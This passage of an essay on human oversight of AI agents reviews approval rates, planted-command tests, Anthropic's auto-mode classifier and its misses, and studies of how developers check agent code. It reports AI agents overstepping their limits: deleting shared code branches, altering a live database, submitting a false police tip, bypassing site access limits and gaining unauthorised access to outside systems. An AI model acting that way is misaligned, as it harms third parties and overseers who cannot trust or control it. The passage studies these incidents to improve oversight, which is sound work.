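The evidence that working conditions matter is strong but mostly indirect. The jury experiments measured jurors' reactions, and the Polish figures describe a single system. None of this work randomly gave some overseers more time or authority and then counted the faults they caught. A job centre could have tested this by no longer requiring written justifications from a randomly chosen half of its counsellors and having experts judge whether the additional changes they made were right.

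Still, the findings weaken the view that a system's risk class determines the quality of oversight. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers authority and support, but an employer might claim that a "change profile" button, a training course and five minutes per case meet this requirement. The Polish program was so simple that it might not count as an AI system under the Act, although it affected the help available to a third of the unemployed. Classification remains useful for deciding which systems should face stricter requirements, such as a public review, because no government could hold one for every tool its agencies use.

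A counsellor who understood that homelessness was the main obstacle had nowhere to enter it, which also weakens the view that oversight depends on people's capacity to recognise a problem. But authority and time do not ensure good decisions. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many of an algorithm's errors by overriding it, while judges in several American courts used their power to override to detain more people. The tasks and tools differed, so skill may explain only part of the contrast.

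The capacity for restraint that Xie and Cullen describe may matter most in the people who decide whether to adopt a system. A Polish counsellor who recognised an injustice could change only one profile at a time and had to explain each change. A minister who asked before adoption whether a score should exclude a third of the unemployed from most programmes could have prevented the injustice for that whole group.

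## Overseeing AI agents that act in many steps

The overseer of an AI agent has to supervise a sequence of actions instead of judging one output. A programming agent might read 40 files, change 12 of them, run commands on a server and then report that it has finished. The overseer has to decide which of these actions to look at and when.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty and the faults are independent, a task of 100 actions has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one fault. Faults can also surface late, so an agent that misreads a requirement in its third step may build the next 50 steps on the mistake. Some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that agents at the company deleted shared branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction and tried to alter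 a live database. An overseer who reviews only the finished work would find such a mistake too late to prevent the damage.

She could instead approve every action, approve only the risky ones, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

### Approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

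An approval rate, like an override rate, is a poor measure of how well people check. Users who reject 3 per cent of requests could be catching every dangerous command or none. The approval rate for plans is also ambiguous, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic got better evidence by planting a clearly dangerous command among the agent's permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with the agent in a practice environment. The command appeared partway through each session, and approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6 per cent rejected the command. The share was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

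People may be more careful with their own projects than these testers were with a practice task. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it wanted to replace the requests with an automated check. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is what one would expect if people become less attentive as they approve more requests.

The published results don't include how often testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3 per cent of them, as ordinary users did, their sensitivity (d') was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. If a company persuaded testers with that sensitivity to be suspicious enough to catch half of the dangerous commands, they would also reject 21 per cent of the safe ones, and many would soon look for a way to turn the requests off.

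### Sorting actions by risk

Asking the overseer to review fewer actions might preserve her attention. If a sorting system sent her only the actions it flagged as risky, and these included 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, she would need to catch only 17 per cent of the dangerous actions she saw to match the testers' overall rate (0.80 × 0.17 = 0.136). The testers caught that share early in a session, so sorting would improve on their overall rate if fewer requests made her even slightly more attentive.

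Anthropic's "auto mode" sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that only read or search go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, and the user can review and reverse them later. Most other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

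Like legal risk classes, risk tiers for actions have to be defined in advance, but the danger of an action depends on the circumstances. For example, sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public website may leak secrets. Users also set the boundaries too loosely. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

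The classifier can rate an action's danger correctly and still wrongly allow it. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and it let 17 per cent of them through. (With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.) In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history, and the classifier cannot determine what the person meant from a list of dangerous actions.

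### Watching and interrupting

An overseer can also let the agent work without approvals and step in when necessary. Anthropic published data on this in February 2026. Blockchain News reports that new users of Claude Code used automatic approval for every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had reached 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

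Experienced users may have become better at noticing trouble, but there are other explanations. Somebody who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually skilled from the start. They may also take on harder work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they interrupt more often during complex tasks. The default settings required manual approval, so the move to automatic approval may partly reflect people adjusting the product to their taste, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

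These figures don't show whether the interruptions were justified. Experienced users could be stopping nearly twice as many mistakes as beginners, or needlessly halting nearly twice as much good work.

### Confident checks that miss the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, directly measured how well people detect defects in an agent's code. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a programming agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect that the supplied tests did not reveal in another two. In the remaining two, a defect made the tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

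Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
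| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without completing all these stages. The largest loss came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence like this but failed to see what it meant.

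If all 65 checks had been specific to the task and the later stages had gone equally well, participants would have fixed about 42 defects. This estimate may be too high, because the people who chose specific checks may also have been better programmers. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These rates are rough, because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but they suggest that people overseeing agents need to know the work the agents are doing.

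Participants improved from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after seeing their earlier results. They did extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Every participant saw the results, so practice alone might explain the gain. A visible failure may also have helped, though only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

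The experiment also shows which signs of careful work an employer could use. Participants were almost equally confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. But those who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they fixed it, by 0.93 points on average. Successful checks took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Participants also spent more of that time not typing when they fixed the defect (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it), so constant typing would be a misleading sign of diligence.

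The tasks were short and had planted defects, and success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. The detection rates also count only the defects people found, not how often they tried to fix code that was already correct.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Professional developers rely on some of the same weak checks. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. Once the agent started, they rarely watched it in real time and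 spent most of their effort reviewing finished code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four rules of thumb in these reviews:

- **The plan shows what the agent did.** Developers checked the plan in place of the work, although one had seen an agent forget a technical decision hours after making it.
- **Code that passes its tests is correct.** One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all.
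- **A quick look will reveal problems.** Developers skimmed summaries, file lists and the agent's stated reasons.
- **It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in a language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. Another felt more confident when two different agents agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these necessary adaptations, not laziness, because reading everything would cancel much of the time saved. That defence is strongest for prototypes, where several developers deliberately checked less. The second rule fails when defects are silent. The fourth leads people to do the least checking on the subjects they know least about. Two agents that agree may also be making the same mistake.

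Interviews record only what developers say they do, so they can't measure how many faults the developers' rules of thumb let through. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small tasks. Anthropic now promotes letting agents run for hours, and a quick look at the end is a weaker check on that much work.

### Mistakes found months later

Developers review what their agents produce, but a mistake can go unnoticed for much longer when nobody is waiting for the result. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an evaluation in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits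 a false tip* (2026).

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Ava Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The website's handling of the tip had limited the harm long before any overseer knew about it.

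Two days later, Anthropic described the wider pattern in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude had run commands on a server and obtained data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

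The false tip is hard to catch by sorting actions by type, because filling in a web form is usually harmless and only the content of the page made this one serious. An overseer watching live might have noticed the problem, but so might a person who stopped to ask, before the evaluation began, what an agent could do to the public on randomly chosen pages. Asking that question could have protected every website in the evaluation. Xie and Cullen's idea of restraint fits this decision to stop and ask beforehand well.

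A second case shows how hard it is to search for mistakes afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An overseer who also believed it was a simulation could have approved every action in good faith, because she would have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

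Anthropic found three of the incidents with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did. That search left out a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap only in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first automated scan selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. At one minute per transcript, that review would take a person about 85 working years, so Anthropic had to automate it.

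### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents damage the abilities that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each of the agent's steps. The agent produces material faster than she can read it, so she starts to approve it quickly. She also loses practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

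They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users will reward confident plans that are easy to skim. Training will then produce more such plans, and users will check even less.

Parts of this argument have more support than others. The testers' detection rate fell within a session, but a rest might reverse the decline. Evidence of lasting skill loss is weaker because the colonoscopy studies conflict, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it with an experiment.

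They group their remedies under six headings:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and submits all the related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and watches for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant |
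| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | The person who approves an output does not benefit from its approval |

Friction adds effort to a decision, whereas decision design reduces the number of decisions. An organisation could combine them by asking overseers for fewer decisions and requiring more thought on each. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to evaluate performance. Review time would also stop being a useful signal once overseers knew about it, since anyone can leave a request open for longer before clicking "approve". Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the remedies on people who oversee agents.

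One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. The better results in the second half of the programming experiment suggest that people can adapt quickly if they find out what they missed, although in ordinary work they often don't find out.

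### The case for automated checks

If people approve almost everything, an employer could automate the routine checks. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), while the testers blocked 143. The length of the session made no difference to the automated check's performance.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They rejected 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5 per cent (6 of 116) of those it let through. Dangerous commands that were hard for the machine to detect seem to have been hard for people too. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

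Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and percentages of flagged sessions do not measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

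The early version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17 per cent of real overreaching actions, and the company wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks for properties that need no judgement. The two positions differ most over how receiving fewer routine requests affects the overseer. She may have more attention for serious ones, and dangerous actions will make up a larger share of what she sees, which should help her notice them. But she will also see less of the agent's ordinary behaviour and may find it harder to tell when something is unusual.

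Reviewing plans may be a better use of a user's attention than reviewing single commands, because users already reject plans far more often and see a plan before the agent has done any damage. Anthropic could measure how well users spot danger in plans by inserting a dangerous step into some of them, as it did with single commands.
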